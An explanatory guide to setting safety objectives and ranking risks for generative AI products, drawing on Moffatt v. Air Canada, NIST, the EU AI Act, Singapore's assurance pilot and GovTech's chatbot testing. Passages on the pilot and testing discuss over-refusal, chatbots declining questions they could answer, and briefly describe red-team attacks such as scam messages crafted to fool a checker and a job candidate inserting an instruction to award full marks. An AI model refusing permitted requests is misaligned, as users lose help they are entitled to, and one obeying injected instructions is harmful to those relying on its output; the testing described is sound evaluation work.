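# How to set safety objectives and risk priorities for a generative AI product

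## Safety objectives, risk events and tolerable risk

A generative AI product uses a model to write text, make images or carry out tasks at a person's request. These models make mistakes that their developers cannot fully predict or eliminate through testing. Anyone who releases such a product therefore has to decide which failures matter most, how often each can happen before the harm outweighs the product's usefulness, and how to check that the product stays within those limits. Safety objectives record these decisions. They differ widely between products, even products that run on the same model, because a false sentence in a patient's notes can do more harm than one in a bedtime story.

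### Terms

A hypothetical recipe assistant on a supermarket's website illustrates three terms. The *application* is the whole product that a customer uses, including the model and its instructions, sources, filters and interface. Here, the source is the shop's recipe collection, the filter turns away medical questions, and the interface is a chat window. The *use case* is the task that the developer built the product to do for stated users, here suggesting dinners to adult customers. The *context of use* covers the circumstances that affect the consequences of a failure, such as whom it affects, who checks the output and what it leads to. A customer cooking for a guest with a nut allergy uses the assistant in a different context from a customer using up carrots, even though both use the same chat window.

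A *risk event* is an occurrence in which the product's output or action could harm someone. If the assistant suggests a "nut-free" dessert made with almonds, that is a risk event but not yet a harm, because the cook may notice the almonds or nobody at the table may be allergic. *Severity* is how bad the harm would be if it happened, including whether anyone could undo it. An allergic reaction can kill, so it is far more severe than a spoiled pudding that costs a few dollars. *Likelihood* is how often the developer should expect the harm in real use. For the almond dessert, it is much lower than the rate at which the assistant gets ingredients wrong.

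*Risk tolerance* is how much of a given risk the organisation will accept in return for the product's benefits. The supermarket might accept one bland or unworkable recipe in fifty but almost no mislabelled nuts. A *safety objective* turns that tolerance into a checkable statement of which harm to prevent, for whom, and to what level. For example, when customers mention an allergy, no more than one recipe in 100,000 should contain the allergen, with every recipe automatically checked against its ingredient list. "The assistant should be safe" is not a safety objective because no test could show that the assistant had failed to meet it.

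Official definitions of risk combine likelihood and severity, but they differ on whether the likelihood is that of an event or of harm. *Framing Risk* (2023), part of the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), combines the probability of an event with the size of its consequences. The EU AI Act, as worded on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, combines the probability of harm with the severity of that harm. The difference matters in practice because a developer who counts wrong answers knows how often they occur but not how often they harm anyone.

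### From a false answer to a loss: Moffatt v. Air Canada

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, shows how a chatbot's wrong answer led to a loss, because the claimant had to prove each step. On 11 November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario. That day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, which are reduced prices for people travelling because of a death in the family. According to the decision, the chatbot replied that a customer who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. This was false, because the airline's bereavement page, which the reply linked to, ruled out claims made after travel.

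Moffatt believed the answer and bought a ticket to Toronto for $794.98 (all sums are in Canadian dollars) and, five days later, a ticket home for $845.38. An Air Canada employee had said by phone that the bereavement fare would be about $380 each way, but nothing in the evidence suggests that the employee mentioned the rule on late claims. Moffatt applied for the reduction on 17 November, well within the 90 days, and exchanged emails with the airline over the winter. In February 2023 a representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline still did not refund the difference.

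Moffatt's claim was for negligent misrepresentation, which required him to show that Air Canada owed him a duty of care, that the statement was untrue or misleading, that the airline made it negligently, that he reasonably relied on it, and that this reliance caused him a loss. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and said the airline was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot. Air Canada could not explain why customers should have to check one part of its website against another. The tribunal also accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute at full price.

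The tribunal put the price paid at $1,630.36 and the price that Moffatt should have paid at $979.48, and awarded the difference of $650.88. Interest of $36.14 and tribunal fees of $125 brought the total to $812.02. (The decision contains two small slips of addition. Its own line items give a difference of $670.88.)

Air Canada had a safeguard of sorts in the link to the correct page, but it failed because nothing gave a customer in a hurry a reason to doubt the answer above it. The airline could easily have undone the harm with a refund in November 2022, but it let the dispute run for fifteen months. An airline could set a safety objective that its chatbot gives no refund rule that differs from the published policy, and that if it does, the airline honours what the chatbot told the customer.

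The case is weaker evidence about generative AI than its fame suggests. Air Canada never told the tribunal what kind of system the chatbot was, and the law firm McMillan's *A Word of Caution* points out that the decision leaves unclear whether it used AI at all. This does not affect the tribunal's reasoning on liability, which treated the chatbot like any other page of the site. NIST describes the same path in the generative AI companion to its framework, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), usually known as the Generative AI Profile. It says the danger of *hallucination*, false or unsupported output presented as fact, arises when users believe the content, often because of its confident tone, and then act on it or pass it on.

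### Google's advice to developers

Moffatt's loss came from one risk event, but a developer with a new product faces dozens of possible ones and needs to know what order to work in. Google suggests an order in its safety guidance for the Gemini API, which outside developers use to build applications on Google's Gemini models. The guidance makes the owner of each application responsible for knowing who its users are and what harm the application might do.

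The developer first researches the end users and anyone else whom the results might affect. This can involve reading studies from the field, watching how people use similar apps, or running surveys and informal interviews. The next step is to judge how likely and how serious each harm is. Google compares deciding which risks to tackle, and how hard, to triaging bugs in a software project, where a team fixes a bug that deletes customers' files before it fixes a crooked button. The developer then chooses mitigations, which can be filters or changes to the product itself. For example, Google suggests offering a menu of prompts that work safely instead of an empty box, or expanding a user's outline instead of writing a whole email from nothing. The developer then tests the product, and keeps changing and retesting it until the results suit the application. After release, the developer monitors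 feedback and usage, because testing can "never guarantee perfection".

Developers have to take more care over misinformation in an app that writes essays about real events than in one that writes stories for entertainment. Similarly, a haiku generator made for fun probably poses less severe risks than a tool that law firms use to summarise documents and draft contracts. But Google points out that a wider variety of people may use the haiku app, so it may receive more hostile inputs, and more innocent ones that happen to trigger a harmful reply. A developer should therefore rank the risks within each product before ranking products against each other. The haiku app, for example, needs little checking for factual errors but may need more testing for abusive verse than the legal tool does.

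Google also writes that an application whose outputs are reviewed by experts before anyone acts on them might count as less likely to produce harmful outputs than the identical application without review. Strictly, both produce the same outputs. Review lowers the chance that a harmful output reaches somebody who relies on it, but only while the reviewer actually reads the outputs.

Google advises developers to set a minimum acceptable level for each safety metric (a *pass mark*) before testing, so that they don't choose the standard after seeing the results. It doesn't specify any levels or provide a severity scale. It defines safety in terms of harm to the application's users, but also tells developers to study other people the application affects. A product's definition of safety should cover both groups.

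### What people notice and what they miss

Research with users helps only with the risks that users can see. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University surveyed 960 people in the United States to find out how well people recognize such risks (*What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, 2026). They started from 12 "failure modes", recurring ways in which the making, release or use of generative AI goes wrong, and wrote two short scenarios for each. Most scenarios featured a fictional chatbot called Waso, and many drew on reported incidents. Eight specialists in responsible AI checked the scenarios, and four of them reviewed each one. For 21 of the 24 scenarios, at least three of the four reviewers agreed that the scenario showed the intended failure. The researchers discussed the other three and reclassified two.

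Each participant saw one randomly chosen scenario. Some read only the use case and said what might go wrong. Others also read about the failure and rated how likely something similar was in the real world. Everyone then described a possible consequence and rated its likelihood.

People who saw only the use case mostly named faults visible in an output. They named poor quality in 27.8% of their answers and hallucination in 26.7%. They rarely mentioned how developers collect and use data, malicious use, or a company's failure to explain what its model cannot do. They were much better at foreseeing consequences, and the consequences they named depended on the context of use. Two scenarios showed the same failure, a lapse of common sense. In one, the chatbot told a quiz host that no African country begins with K, and participants foresaw false beliefs and a loss of trust. In the other, it put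 a cereal containing nuts into a recipe for a guest with an allergy, and they foresaw bodily injury. Within each scenario, participants tended to name the same harms whether or not they had read about the failure.

Participants rated physical harms as less likely than other kinds. They may be right, since Li and colleagues note that physical harms are also the rarest kind in public incident reports. Some people also become more careful as the stakes rise. One participant who had asked AI for recipes would not do so for a guest with an allergy, because "it could be life and death".

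The sample limits how far these results generalize. Some 85% of participants had used ChatGPT, against 34% of US adults in a Pew Research Center survey, and only about 20 people answered each of the 48 versions of the questionnaire. The pattern can still help a developer decide whom to consult. Prospective users are good informants about how an error would harm them, but a developer needs specialists and incident records to identify faults that begin in the training data or in the way a company releases its product. Of the participants, 48.9% wanted governments and regulators to deal with the potential harms, 46.7% named AI companies and 11.6% named end users.

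### A simple model of expected harm

A rough formula puts likelihood and severity together:

**expected harm = uses × chance of a bad output × chance that someone relies on it × loss**

The third term is the chance that someone relies on a bad output once it has appeared, and the last is the average loss when they do. The table applies the formula to Google's essay and story apps, using entirely invented numbers.

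| | Factual essay app | Story app |
|---|---|---|
| Uses per month | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Chance that an output contains a false statement | 2% | 2% |
| Chance that someone relies on it | 20% | 0.1% |
| Average loss | $15 | $5 |
| Expected harm per month | $6,000 | $10 |

Both apps produce 2,000 outputs with false statements a month. In the essay app, 400 of them mislead someone, perhaps a student who loses marks or a writer who has to publish a correction, compared with two in the story app. The expected harm is 600 times as large in the essay app because users rely on false statements 200 times as often and the average loss is three times as large.

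Developers can also use the formula to decide what to work on. Halving the error rate would save $3,000 a month in the essay app and $5 in the story app. Showing sources beside each claim might save the essay app more, without any change to the model. If it cut reliance on false statements from 20% to 5%, it would save $4,500 a month. The story app's developers should work on other bad outputs, such as violent or sexual material that the reader did not want, and decide how tightly to filter fiction.

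The accuracy of these estimates depends on their inputs. A developer can count uses and measure false statements in a test, but reliance and loss are largely guesswork until the product has real users. NIST also warns that risks measured in a laboratory may differ from those that emerge in operation.

Rare catastrophes are hard to see in an average, even when the inputs are perfect. Suppose that once in a million uses the essay app accuses a real, private person of a crime, and that this costs the person $50,000 in lost work (again, invented figures). The expected harm is $5,000 a month, slightly less than the harm from ordinary errors. But in about nine months out of ten the app makes no such accusation, and a test with 1,000 typical prompts has roughly a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing one. The developer therefore has to test with prompts designed to provoke it. Google suggests judging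 a product on its worst performance across the test set instead of its average, and for some failures a developer may want a *hard gate*, a requirement for which a single test failure blocks release. If the possible loss is a death, the formula requires a dollar value for it, which many people would refuse to set.

The average also doesn't show who is harmed. The 400 people misled by ordinary errors at least had the use of the app, while the person it accused may never have heard of it. NIST notes that the communities a system harms are not always its direct users. A company that counts only its own costs will make the loss term even smaller. Air Canada's chatbot error cost the airline nothing until Moffatt pursued the claim, and a calculation based on the airline's costs would have recorded no loss for any passenger who gave up after the first refusal.

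### Who decides what is tolerable

NIST leaves the level of tolerable risk to the organisation. It defines risk tolerance as readiness to bear risk to achieve one's objectives, and says the right level depends heavily on the application and use case. The organisation should first follow any laws, industry norms and professional rules that apply, and define a reasonable tolerance itself where there are none. NIST considers trying to eliminate all risk counterproductive because it spreads scarce resources over trivial faults. But if severe harm is already occurring, significant harm is imminent or catastrophic risks are present, development and deployment should stop until the organisation can manage the risk. The provider should also document the risk that remains after its safeguards. The 2023 framework is voluntary, and NIST is now revising it. Its weakness is that the organisation setting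 the tolerance usually profits from the product.

The EU AI Act takes part of that decision away from the company by tying duties to a product's *intended purpose*. This is the use the provider intends, including its specific context and conditions, as stated in instructions, technical documentation and sales material. Certain purposes make a system "high-risk". National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among the fields concerned. A system in one of these fields is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. According to the European Commission's *Article 6* page, this exception never applies to a system that profiles people.

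Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which are not binding, a provider cannot avoid the duties just by describing its system's purpose narrowly in the terms of service if its advertising contradicts that description. If a company presents a general-purpose system as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat those uses as part of the system's purpose.

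For high-risk systems, the provider must assess risks in intended use and under "reasonably foreseeable misuse", meaning use outside the stated purpose that could result from ordinary human behaviour. According to the European Commission's *Article 9* page, the provider must also reduce the remaining risk to a level judged acceptable, test the system against metrics and probability thresholds it set in advance to suit the system's purpose, and consider whether the system is likely to harm people under 18 or other vulnerable groups. The Act gives no figure for "acceptable", so the provider has to propose one and defend it to the authorities.

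Most of those duties do not apply yet. An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses in the listed fields and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The Act's transparency rules have applied since 2 August 2026, and its bans on systems that generate non-consensual sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material have applied since 2 December 2026.

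## Seventeen products in one pilot: how purpose decides which risks come first

In 2025, 17 organisations let outside specialists test their generative AI products, and first had to decide which risks were worth testing. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) and its non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, ran the exercise, called the Global AI Assurance Pilot. The foundation calls the 17 organisations *deployers*, and each worked with one or two of 16 testing firms. About half of the 33 participants were based in Singapore, and the rest came from eight other places, including Taiwan, France and the United States.

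The testers had to examine the whole application, not just the model inside it. Proofs of concept did not qualify. Nine of the seventeen products were in full production, seven were in beta or open to selected users, and one was still in testing. Twelve served an organisation's own staff and five served the public.

Deployers of 15 of the 17 products named inaccuracy as a priority. The next most common priorities were breaches of rules specific to the use case and harmful content, each named for nine products. But "inaccuracy" covers very different failures. In a hospital it can mean a miscounted polyp, and in a scam checker it can mean a fraudulent message that passes as genuine. Deployers therefore can't decide what to test from the category alone.

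The pilot is better evidence of how organisations choose risks than of whether they choose well. The organisers did not ask for the test results, so nobody can compare the deployers' priorities with the failures that the testers found. The deployers picked the risks themselves, then picked a subset to test in the time available. They also volunteered for outside scrutiny, which probably makes them more careful than most. Of the 17 products, 12 had a person in the loop, so the pilot offers few examples of ranking risks when nobody checks the output.

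### Six purposes and their metrics

The table covers six of the products and mostly follows the AI Verify Foundation's *Risk Assessment and Test Design*. Each risk listed is one that the deployer considered important, though some deployers considered other risks important too.

| Product | Purpose | Priority risk | Metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheckMate | Checks suspicious messages for WhatsApp users | A scam passes as genuine | Rate of misclassified messages |
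| Changi General Hospital's summariser | Summarises colonoscopy reports and recommends follow-up | Wrong facts or advice for a patient | Agreement with experts' facts and recommendations |
| Mind Interview | Scores job candidates' answers | Unfair bias | Impact ratios by sex, race and both together |
| Standard Chartered's email generator | Drafts emails from wealth managers to clients | Breach of rules on investment advice | Rates of hallucination and contradiction; similarity of repeated drafts |
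| HealthHub assistant | Answers the public's health questions | Content that harms someone's wellbeing | Five-point scale for handling out-of-policy requests |
| AskMax | Answers travellers' questions at Changi Airport | *Over-refusal*: declining questions it should answer | Share of refusals that were unjustified |

Because CheckMate's users forward messages that may be scams, it will face criminals who want it to call their messages genuine. According to the AI Verify Foundation's *On-demand Scam and Online Fact-checker Using Agentic Workflow* (2025), the volunteers who run the service therefore gave priority to small changes in a scam that a person would overlook but that would mislead the model. The British testing firm Advai began with 450 prompts from existing collections, most of them attacks on language models in general, but these turned out to be a poor guide to how well CheckMate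 would resist attacks. Advai's experts then wrote 386 prompts and used a model to generate 380 more. Writing good ones was hard because a successful attack has to deceive both the checker and the person who received the scam. A message full of strange instructions might get past the model, but few people would send money in response to it.

The health and airport assistants both answer questions from the public, but their testers treated refusals in opposite ways. The AI Verify Foundation's *HealthHub AI Conversational Assistant* (2025) describes how the testing firm AIDX used hostile prompts about matters such as unsafe self-medication and gave the assistant a better score for refusing requests outside its policy. An assistant that refused everything would also score well, so this can't be the only measure. AskMax, the airport assistant, is partly meant to reduce the work of front-line staff,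 and a traveller it turns away for no reason goes back to the information desk. According to the AI Verify Foundation's *AskMax*, one of its two testers, Guardrails AI, therefore ran about 100 simulated conversations on each topic and looked for refusals of questions that the airport's own material could answer.

The over-refusal metric divides unjustified refusals by all refusals, so it can favour the worse assistant. Suppose one assistant wrongly refuses 5 of 1,000 proper questions and rightly refuses 5 improper ones, which gives it a score of 50%. A second wrongly refuses 200 of 1,000 proper questions and rightly refuses 800 improper ones, so it gets a better score of 20%, although travellers would much prefer the first. Dividing unjustified refusals by the number of proper questions instead gives 0.5% and 20%, which ranks the two correctly.

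Standard Chartered's metrics have a different weakness, which is that they don't test for the bank's stated worry, breaking the rules on investment advice. The AI Verify Foundation's *Wealth Relationship Manager Client Engagement Mail* (2025) describes a tool that drafts emails from client data and the bank's market outlook. The metrics in the table measure whether a draft agrees with its sources and whether the same inputs produce similar drafts. An email could pass both tests and still recommend an unsuitable fund. Compliance needs its own test, such as having a compliance officer mark drafts written for clients with different appetites for risk.

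Mind Interview's tool scores answers to an employer's top three interview questions and shows the scores to hiring managers. Bias came first among its risks because New York City's Local Law 144 requires a bias audit of automated hiring tools. The testing firm Fairly AI followed the law's approach, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *AI-enabled Candidate Screening and Evaluation (HR)* (2025). An *impact ratio* divides one group's success rate by that of the most successful group, and Fairly AI required at least 80%. If 50% of male profiles and 38% of female profiles scored above the median, the ratio would be 76% and the tool would fail. Fairly AI varied the sex and race in invented profiles but kept the answers identical, so it could attribute any gap in the scores to those details. Because every profile used the same words, this design cannot detect whether the tool marks down phrasing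 that is more common in one group.

Fairly AI left security out of scope on the grounds that only the employer uses the tool. That is a weak reason because job candidates write the text that the model scores, and one could insert an instruction to award full marks.

A hiring product for jobseekers has different risk priorities from one for employers. *Job Matching with Personalised Insights*, a case study from the pilot's successor programme, covers a JobStreet tool that tells jobseekers how well they fit an advertised post. The case study lists hallucination as the first risk. If the tool tells a jobseeker that she lacks a qualification the employer never asked for, she may not apply.

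### One product from purpose to test data

Changi General Hospital's summariser reads the free-text report of a colonoscopy and the laboratory's report on any tissue removed. A fine-tuned version of Anthropic's model Claude (one given extra training for particular work) extracts eight key facts, such as the number, size and type of polyps. It then recommends when the patient should have the next examination, following guidelines from a US task force. Clinicians use the tool, but its output affects patients. According to the AI Verify Foundation's *Medical Report Summarisation* (2025), the hospital wanted to deploy it widely without having a person verify each summary.

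The main risk is that a wrong fact in the summary leads to a wrong interval before the next examination. If the summary misses a large polyp, the patient may wait years too long. If it invents one, the patient undergoes an unpleasant and unnecessary procedure. The hospital also worried that the tool might add medical advice that the guidelines don't support.

Before the pilot, the hospital had measured the summaries with a widely used open-source quality score. Scores of this kind may weight every claim in a report equally, although a wrong polyp count can invalidate an otherwise perfect summary. The hospital therefore listed the score's unreliability as a risk, because without manual checks nothing else would catch the errors. SoftServe, the testing firm, kept the score as a reference point and added more detailed tests. One compared the eight extracted facts with facts that medical experts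 had confirmed, and another compared the tool's recommendation with the experts'. SoftServe also wrote the guidelines as a computer program and used it to check whether each recommendation followed from the facts the tool extracted.

The separate tests showed that the tool sometimes got a fact wrong but still made the right recommendation, which a single score would have hidden. This can happen because several criteria can lead to the same interval. For example, if a patient has one polyp large enough to require an early return, miscounting the small ones doesn't change the recommendation. For another patient, the same miscount could change the return date. A developer who checks only recommendations would count the first case as a success and miss the error that could affect the second patient.

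SoftServe used about 100 anonymised historical reports and roughly 30 hours of work from the two teams. The results are confidential. A sample of that size is enough to find common faults and improve the prompt, but far too small to justify removing the human check. Even with a perfect score on 100 reports, the true error rate could be almost 3% at the usual 95% confidence level, and SoftServe itself thought the reports too varied for a sample of that size.

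### Rating severity and likelihood

IMDA drew on the pilot and on comments from more than 60 companies for its voluntary testing guidelines. Its *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026) describes two ways to shorten a long list of risks. A developer can start with a comprehensive framework and rate every risk in it, as Standard Chartered did with its tester PwC. This takes longer but leaves a record for regulators. Or the developer can start with what matters most to the organisation and the people it affects, as Changi Airport did. This is quicker, but the developer may have to justify the omissions later.

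The second route also makes some use of lists. The airport's other tester, PRISM Eval, sent AskMax about 27,000 hostile prompts in six categories of harmful behaviour. The airport chose those six from the 17 that PRISM Eval's software could already test.

For a formal rating, IMDA lists four factors that affect severity:

- the domain, and whether mistakes in it can damage health, safety or life opportunities
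- the people affected, including those who never use the product and vulnerable groups such as children
- exposure, since a public product can reach more people than an internal one
- connected systems, through which a successful attack could spread.

Likelihood depends on human oversight, the volume of outputs, how open-ended the inputs are and how complex the task is. It also depends on how well the model's developer tested it and whether anyone has fine-tuned it since, because fine-tuning can weaken its safeguards.

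The hospital's summariser rates high on severity because of its domain and because patients cannot see or correct its work. Its exposure is low, since only hospital staff use it. Its narrow input lowers the likelihood of harm, because clinicians supply reports and do not chat with it. But three things raise that likelihood: it has to interpret jargon, it has to apply a guideline with many branches, and it runs on a fine-tuned model. Oversight is the factor most likely to change. If the hospital stopped verifying summaries, harm would become more likely even if the model's error rate stayed the same.

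AskMax has nearly the reverse profile. Its tasks are mostly simple, such as finding a check-in row, and most of its mistakes would delay a traveller or, at worst, make them miss a flight. But anyone can use it through the airport's website or app, people can type whatever they like over several turns, and no clinician checks its answers before people act on them. The airport therefore has good reason to spend much of its effort on strange and hostile inputs, while the hospital should spend most of its effort on ordinary reports.

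IMDA gives no weights for combining the factors, and some of them affect risk in more than one way. Exposure appears under severity, but a public product also attracts more people who try to break it, which raises likelihood. High volume can cancel the benefit of human oversight when a reviewer has hundreds of summaries to approve. The factors work best as prompts for debate within the team, because a total score would hide these interactions.

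### How much to test

IMDA suggests two ways to gain more confidence when the stakes are higher. *Breadth* means covering more topics, kinds of input and user intentions. *Depth* means repeating each test, varying its wording slightly and looking at the worst result as well as the average. A team with little money can run the full set once, then repeat only the prompts that produced borderline answers. IMDA also advises a small, simple test for risks that seem immaterial, such as data leakage from an internal tool. Such a test would have suited the security risk that Fairly AI set aside.

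The number of tests limits which failures a team can expect to see. If a failure occurs in a fraction *p* of uses, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* independent tests is

**1 − (1 − p)ⁿ**

Most testers in the pilot used a few hundred cases. With 300, a team has a 95% chance of catching a failure that happens once in 100 uses, but only a 3% chance of catching one that happens once in 10,000. In a guest article in the pilot's main report, Safeer Mohiuddin of Guardrails AI writes that about 10,000 prompts will catch such a rare failure with 99.99% confidence. In fact, 10,000 prompts give only a 63% chance, and 99.99% would take about 92,000. This strengthens his conclusion that teams should aim their tests at likely weak points instead of relying on large numbers of prompts. IMDA also leaves each organisation to decide separately what score a product needs to pass.

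### CREX: a small company's first list

IMDA illustrates its method with CREX, a startup whose platform turns hotels' invoices, purchase records and electricity bills into estimates of their carbon emissions. CREX joined an incubator programme run by Meta and at first did not know where to begin with risks. With guidance from IMDA and the consultancy Deloitte, it wrote down how customers would normally use the platform, then asked which risks were relevant to that use and important.

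CREX's first risk was inaccuracy, because a wrong emissions figure defeats the purpose of the report. Another was manipulation, since a hotel that wants to look green, for example, might induce the system to report zero emissions. CREX also named data leakage, because the platform handles companies' private records. False figures matter more because CREX expects other AI systems to read its reports and rank hotels for travellers. A person might dismiss a report that a 300-room hotel has no emissions, but a ranking system might put that hotel at the top. IMDA reports that CREX now bases its development cycles on this assessment, but gives no test results to show whether the product became more accurate.

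### Can software choose the risks?

CREX needed advice from two outside organisations to produce a list of three risks. Researchers at IBM have been looking for a more systematic way to identify risks. *Developing a Risk Identification Framework for Foundation Model Uses* (Piorkowski, Richards and colleagues, 2025) divides the description of a product into layers. In the paper, a *use case* is a whole field, such as hiring and promotion. A *use* is the specific problem, such as analysing videos of job interviews, which most developers would call the use case. The *context* covers who uses the system, where it runs and where its output goes.

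Each layer can add its own risks. Using a product for hiring makes it subject to the audit law, analyzing video adds dangers that other hiring tools lack, and sending the analysis outside the company adds more. A team can record the model's weaknesses once and carry the record over to the next product, but how much those weaknesses matter depends on the use. The same rate of false summaries may be tolerable for film reviews and dangerous for legal contracts.

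Piorkowski and colleagues turned this into three questionnaires, for the people who define the use, the people who acquire the model and the people who build the product. They tried the questionnaires on five risks, for which a panel of five specialists supplied 14 warning conditions. In their example, a chatbot for a tourist attraction's visitor centre, they flag prompt injection, an attack in which someone's text overrides the developer's instructions, because strangers can type into the chatbot and see its replies. They would also flag toxic content if the model's documents and public tests contain nothing about it. This caution produces long lists of risks when there is little documentation. They treat ranking the flagged risks as outside the scope of their paper.

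In *LITMUS*, Tirupathi, Daly and colleagues (2026) automated part of the work. (IBM's system is unrelated to Litmus, a testing service for Singapore's government agencies.) LITMUS combines a product description and a type of risk into a claim, such as "unfair discrimination is a risk in a car's speech-command system". It splits this into smaller claims, searches the web for relevant texts and estimates whether they support each one. If more than half of the smaller claims are supported, LITMUS marks the risk as relevant and lists its sources.

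The researchers tested LITMUS on 320 pairs of products and risks. For 200 of them, they took real incidents from the AI Incident Database and had a model rewrite each one as a description of the product before anything went wrong. For the other 120, ChatGPT invented products to which a given risk should not apply. The researchers gave every pair to both LITMUS and GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, in two versions, one stating that the risk applied and the other that it did not. The *F1 score* combines the share of real risks found with the share of warnings that were correct, with 1 being a perfect score.

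| Wording | System | Real risks found (of 200) | False alarms (of 120) | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "is a risk" | GPT-OSS-120B | 199 | 32 | 0.92 |
| "is a risk" | LITMUS | 196 | 33 | 0.91 |
| "is not a risk" | GPT-OSS-120B | 200 | 55 | 0.87 |
| "is not a risk" | LITMUS | 177 | 11 | 0.91 |

With the first wording, the two did equally well. With the second, GPT-OSS-120B missed nothing but raised false alarms for 46% of the harmless pairs. Tirupathi and colleagues conclude that it is biased towards finding a risk in any product, while LITMUS is insensitive to the wording. Their counts only partly support the claim about LITMUS. Its F1 score stayed the same, but its false alarms fell from 33 to 11 and the real risks it missed rose from 4 to 23. (The paper also gives its accuracy with the second wording as 0.94, whereas the counts give 0.89.)

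The F1 scores are less impressive when compared with a trivial baseline. A program that labelled all 320 pairs "risk" would find every real risk, raise 120 false alarms and score 0.77, but it would be useless because it wouldn't help a team choose what to test. The researchers' taxonomy has 24 types of risk, and many teams in the pilot had 50 to 100 hours in total for testing. A team that divided its time equally among all 24 could give each about two to four hours, so a hospital would spend as long testing for toxic language as checking polyp counts.

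LITMUS can make the same mistake. In one published example, a tool analyses data to improve vehicle fleets and driver safety. LITMUS gives exposure to toxic content a probability of 0.98 because it found a text explaining that AI training data taken from public websites often contains such content. That is true of a great many AI products, so it doesn't help a fleet manager decide which risk to tackle first. LITMUS can also wrongly dismiss a risk. For a tool that forecasts house prices, it rejected the risk of poor performance because it found studies of accurate forecasting models. The tool's description came from Zillow, an American property company that had closed its home-buying business after inaccurate price predictions.

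The labels in the test are open to dispute. Tirupathi and colleagues accept that well-informed experts can disagree about whether a risk applies, partly because they care about different harms. Three experts checked 50 of LITMUS's outputs, and pairs of them agreed 72% of the time on average. The researchers therefore present LITMUS as a way to gather evidence for people to judge. It does not estimate how likely or severe a harm is, or distinguish risks to users from risks to other people. It can also miss dangers that nobody has written about yet, so experts still have to anticipate new ones.

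## Government chatbots in Singapore: setting a pass mark

Singapore's Government Technology Agency (GovTech) has chosen a pass mark and explained much of its reasoning. The agency tested two public chatbots before launch, then began turning its tests into Litmus, a service for other agencies. By default, a product passes Litmus if at least 95% of its answers are safe. How much protection that gives depends on the questions in the test, what counts as a safe answer and whom the unsafe answers could hurt.

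### Three groups of risk

Goh, Khoo and colleagues (2025) describe GovTech's method in *Measuring What Matters*. They advise developers to collect risks from published frameworks and the law, ask how each would show up in their own product, and check the list with legal, technical, product and compliance staff. The priorities depend on the product. A maker of aircraft parts may not worry about hateful content, but a wrong technical answer could make a part unsafe. In a companion chatbot on social media, an occasional factual error matters less than hateful content, which could hurt the person talking to it.

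For its own chatbots, GovTech gave priority to three groups of risk.

| Group | What it covers | Harm to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Undesirable content | Hate, insults, sexual content, violence, self-harm and other misconduct | Psychological harm to people, damage to the agency's reputation |
| Specialised advice | Legal, financial and medical matters | Physical or financial harm to someone who acts on unqualified advice |
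| Political content | Domestic politics, geopolitics, and policies on race and religion | An appearance of bias that weakens trust in an apolitical civil service |

The last two groups matter more to a government than to most companies. People may give a chatbot's advice more weight because it comes from the government. GovTech's examples of political risk include a request to summarise the day's debate in Parliament, which a news app should answer.

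GovTech split four kinds of undesirable content into two levels of severity. Hateful content runs from negative stereotypes at the first level to calls for violence at the second. Self-harm runs from suicidal thoughts to an attempt in progress. Misconduct covers behaviour that people condemn but that isn't criminal at the first level, and crime at the second. The levels allow a proportionate response, such as a warning for discriminatory language and a ban for hate speech. Where possible, GovTech took its definitions from the law. Its list of groups protected from hateful content draws on Singapore's Workplace Fairness Act, which names characteristics such as age, nationality, sex and marital status.

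Specialised advice has no levels, although a wrong answer about a drug overdose is far worse than one about a cough. The medical category is also very broad, covering any text about symptoms, treatments or access to healthcare. A chatbot that avoided all of this could not tell a resident where the nearest clinic is. GovTech partly addresses this by choosing tests to suit each product. It would exempt a biology tutor chatbot from the medical-advice test because the tutor is supposed to discuss medical matters. The tutor still needs a narrower test, since a student may ask about their own symptoms during a lesson.

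None of the three groups covers hallucination. A chatbot could refuse every hostile prompt and still give a pensioner the wrong rule about a benefit. Goh and colleagues note that their safety score does not measure usefulness, which needs its own test. Accuracy also needs its own test, and the British government's GOV.UK Chat has a separate score for it.

### Testing two chatbots

GovTech wrote 1,600 basic prompts, each meant to provoke one kind of unsafe answer. Some used Singlish, the local form of English that mixes in Malay, Tamil and Chinese dialects, because models trained mainly on Western text may misunderstand it. GovTech then combined the basic prompts with known attack techniques to make 33,600 intermediate prompts. The team kept the two sets separate, which let it see how well each chatbot resisted a more skilful user.

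The testers sent prompts to each complete chatbot application and looked only at the replies, as a member of the public would. The safety score was the share of replies that were safe.

Deciding what "safe" means is harder. Ready-made classifiers can spot slurs or threats, but they don't account for each product's purpose. Goh and colleagues give the example of a shop's refund chatbot that replies kindly and sensibly to a message about self-harm. A classifier would pass the reply, but the shop may not want the chatbot to discuss self-harm at all. Goh and colleagues therefore suggest using refusal as a stand-in for safety in such cases.

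A simple program can detect refusals by looking for phrases such as "I cannot". This worked less well in the pilot, because the two chatbots had different instructions and replied in different ways. Using another language model as a judge worked best across the varied replies. Goh and colleagues advise checking any such judge against human markers, but they don't publish its error rate. They report that the tests exposed risks early enough for the developers to fix them before release, and that the people responsible for the chatbots became more confident in them. They don't publish either chatbot's score, so outsiders can't tell whether that confidence was justified.

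Counting refusals works poorly for crises, which the refund example doesn't cover. Someone who writes to a government chatbot about suicide needs a helpline number or a person to talk to, but a bare "I can't help with that" would count as a success. IMDA asks for a clear way of handling crises such as suicide and abuse. For these prompts, the judge should check that the chatbot directed the user to help.

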